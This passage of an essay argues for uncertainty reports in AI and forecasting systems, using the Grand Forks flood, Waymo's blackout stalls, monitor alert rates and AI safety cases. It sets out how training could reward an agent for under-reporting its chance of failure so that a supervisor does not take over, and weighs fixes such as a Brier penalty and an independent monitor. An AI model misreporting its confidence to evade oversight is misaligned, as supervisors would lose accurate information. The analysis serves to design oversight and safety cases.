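Some doubts can't be expressed as a number. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who visits a doctor often with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. A system could give probabilities for various illnesses and miss the most important questions: whether to ask about abuse, what to write down and what risk the patient would run by answering. The paper proposes that professional communities should decide together how systems express such concerns. In this case, a system might suggest giving the patient more time to talk.

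This is a good objection to reports that contain only numbers, but the premise also allows the information to be given in words. The doctor's difficulty is also partly about values. A system could estimate the chance of abuse from the pattern of visits, but the doctor would still have to decide whether it is right to ask.

A more serious worry is that whoever writes the report may shape it. The weather service did this in a small way. On April 3, before the blizzard, its river model indicated a peak that might be well below 49 feet, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower the published figure. They may have been right to be careful, but readers couldn't know that the 49-foot figure partly reflected their judgment about what to publish.

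Developers have reasons to make reports look good, and training can give a model similar incentives. Suppose a supervisor takes over any task for which an agent reports more than a 10% chance of failure, and training rewards the agent with 1 for each task it completes itself. If the true chance of failure is 40%, the agent gets nothing for reporting it honestly but an average of 0.6 for reporting 10%.

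The developer could subtract the Brier penalty from the first section, multiplied by a weight w. Reporting 10% instead of 40% raises the expected penalty by w × 0.3², or 0.09w, so honesty pays only if w is above 6.7. Even with w at 20, the agent would gain by reporting 10% for any true risk between 10% and about 29%. (The developer would also have to know how tasks would have ended without the takeover, which is possible in a simulation but rarely elsewhere.)

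A simpler approach is to have a separate monitor write the reports and to train it only on their accuracy. Outsiders can then compare a dated record of every report with what happened. This comparison doesn't help with failures too rare to appear in the record. A developer can also still choose which results to publish, so outsiders need access to the whole record.

### Acting in time

A report can be accurate and still come too late. In the final days at East Grand Forks, forecasters raised the expected peak by half a foot to a foot at a time. According to the agency's review, this encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" to the levees until they could no longer shift their efforts to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. If the April 14 forecast had shown a real chance of a 54-foot peak, the cities would have had about four days to decide what to give up, as Fargo did upstream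 when it gave up some streets to save the rest.

They might not have used those days well. When the agency's reviewers asked people what kind of forecast they wanted, some preferred a single best estimate, some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value, and some wanted a range only if it was narrow. But people did act on a warning when they understood it. Sales of flood insurance rose sharply after the agency's director warned of record flooding in very plain language at a press conference in March.

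Reports can also arrive in time but be too numerous to handle. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's self-driving taxis, which rely on machine learning, normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

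City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and waited 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a state regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports.

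Each request may have been sensible on its own, but the cars' predictions became uncertain at the same time and for the same reason. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute and usually gets 10. If a power cut triples the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A company that staffs its team for independent requests makes the same mistake as the reservoir operator who treats seven linked days as independent.

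Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is compatible with Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo's remedy was to reduce how often its cars request help. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars don't need to contact anyone at an unlit traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is a sensible use of information that no single car had. Whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often remote workers had prevented mistakes at such junctions, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

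Constant warnings cause the same failure more slowly. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous steps and 5% of the others. The supervisor gets about 509 warnings, and only 9 of them are real. A supervisor who found that about 98 of every 100 warnings were false would be tempted to stop reading them.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of warnings, but the supervisor would then miss more of the dangerous steps. It is often better to warn only about steps that could do lasting harm. If these include one in twenty of the harmless steps and all the dangerous ones, false warnings fall from about 500 to 25, and the monitor still catches 9 of the 10 dangerous steps. The developer should also assume that the supervisor has a fixed amount of time for warnings, and test what happens when many arrive at once.

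### Is the harm avoided worth the cost?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, and its users miss 20 harmful errors that cost 1,000 each. The developer adds uncertainty reports that flag 10 of these errors along with 50 harmless decisions. Checking each flag costs 20, so checking all 60 costs 1,200. The users act in time on 6 of the 10 flagged errors, which saves 6,000, or 4,800 after subtracting the cost of checking.

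Now suppose the reports also reassure users, who check unflagged decisions less carefully and miss 5 errors they would have caught. Those errors cost 5,000, so the reports now do slightly more harm than good. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why misplaced trust is a strong objection to the last premise. This can happen even if the reports are no worse than before, because their presence alone changes how people behave.

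One reply is to tell users how much risk remains when there is no warning. In this example, 10 of the 940 unflagged decisions, or 1 in 94, were already harmful errors that users missed. A user who knows that has less reason to relax. But the experiments in the previous section suggest that wording alone is unreliable, so developers should measure how many errors people catch with and without the reports.

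A simpler alternative is for the system to act more cautiously when it is unsure, without telling anyone. This works well if the developer knows how harmful each mistake would be, the system controls the outcome and a safe action is always available. For example, Flehmig and colleagues give operators uncertain forecasts of a hydrogen leak but leave the emergency shutdown to a separate, conventional controller, which closes the valves automatically when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Nobody has to interpret a probability at that point, and a faulty forecast can't disable the shutdown.

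Silent caution is much less suitable when several people make decisions in turn. Grand Forks officials added 3 feet to the forecast without knowing whether the forecasters had already added a margin. If both had added one, the city might have paid for protection it did not need. The 49-foot forecast included no margin for a wetter spring, and 3 feet was too little. Caution can also be dangerous. A taxi that stops because of uncertainty seems careful to its passenger, but it may block a fire engine.

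The last premise therefore holds only for some systems. The case for reporting uncertainty is strongest when the same mistake would harm some users more than others, and when users know things the model doesn't and have time to act. Automatic caution is usually better when there are only seconds to respond and stopping is known to be safe. Many systems need both, as the hydrogen example shows.

### Uncertainty inside a safety case

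A developer who relies on uncertainty reports should have to show that they work. In aviation and nuclear power, the usual way to do this is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that link the two.

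Suppose a hospital claims that its insulin system gives a dangerous dose at most once in 10,000 doses. The model alone would give 10 dangerous doses in 10,000. A monitor flags 95% of them, and nurses stop 90% of those flagged. Together they stop 85.5%, which leaves 1.45 dangerous doses in 10,000. The claim is false, even though the monitor and the nurses both perform well. A safety case would expose the error because it requires evidence for every part of the system, including the nurses. A calibration test of the model would provide only part of that evidence.

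Lee and colleagues explain why safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for an aircraft part. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may also have no agreed right answers to test against, and an outside supplier may update the model without notice. Evidence that a monitor flags 95% of dangerous doses applies to the version the hospital tested, so the safety case has to cover what happens after an update.

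The monitor's doubt about a dose is different from an assessor's doubt about the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster can predict sunshine, and someone who has checked the forecaster's record can add that the forecasting process gets such predictions right 95% of the time.

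The assessor's doubt can matter more than the model's. Suppose the hospital changes its claim to at most 2 dangerous doses in 10,000, and an assessor is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because new patients differ from those in the tests, the rate might be 100 in 10,000. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 1.45 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.4 in 10,000

Even if the monitor flagged every dangerous dose for familiar patients, nurses would still fail to stop a tenth of those doses, and the expected rate would fall only to 5.95. The hospital would gain much more from testing the system on new kinds of patients.

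High confidence in a whole argument is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence, especially in components that involve predictions about the future.

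The calculation assumes that doubts about different components are independent and that each claim has only one argument behind it. If two arguments for the same claim each had a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. The hydrogen shutdown provides this kind of separate support because it doesn't rely on the forecasts, but the two share sensor readings, so a bad sensor could affect both.

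Barrett and colleagues also suggest that people outside the company should look for flaws in the argument. At Grand Forks, the claim that the cities would stay dry depended on the river peaking below 52 feet and the levees holding to that height. An outsider who asked for evidence might have learned that the Army Corps of Engineers had a different curve for converting flow into river level, which in hindsight gave a more accurate estimate of the peak.

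### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act will require something close to this for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions for use must declare. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

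The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers give confidence intervals for their devices' test performance.

These rules mostly concern average performance. A device can have a declared accuracy of 94%, with a confidence interval from 92% to 96%, and give a doctor no indication of which patients are likely to be among the 6% it gets wrong. Neither article of the AI Act requires a probability with each prediction. That may be reasonable, since a badly calibrated probability could do more harm than none, but it means a developer can comply without giving users the information this argument depends on.

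### What a sound report contains

A sound report starts from the decision rather than the model. For Grand Forks in early April 1997, such a report could have looked like this.

| Part of the report | What it could have contained |
|---|---|
| The event that matters for the decision | A peak above 52 feet, the level the city is preparing for |
| Its probability, as a range if the evidence is thin | Between 16% and 31% |
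| The likeliest outcome, correctly labelled | 49 feet, with about an even chance of a higher peak |
| The basis for these figures | Errors in earlier forecasts, including 12 past outlooks for this location |
| Anything outside past experience | No measurements exist above 48.8 feet |
| What the forecast leaves out | The blizzard of April 5 and 6, which will probably raise the peak |
| When the next forecast is due | April 14 |
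| Who has to decide, and by when | The city, before crews run out of time to protect higher neighbourhoods |

The forecasters could have filled in almost all of this from their own records. The last row needed information from the city, because only the people building the levees knew how long the work would take.

For a neural network, the report should also identify the model's version and give its record in dangerous cases, including the number of cases. If the system sends reports continuously, its users need to be able to tell a monitor that has crashed from one that has found nothing wrong, since the two can look the same on a screen. The system should therefore send a regular signal that the monitor is working and switch to a safe procedure when that signal stops.
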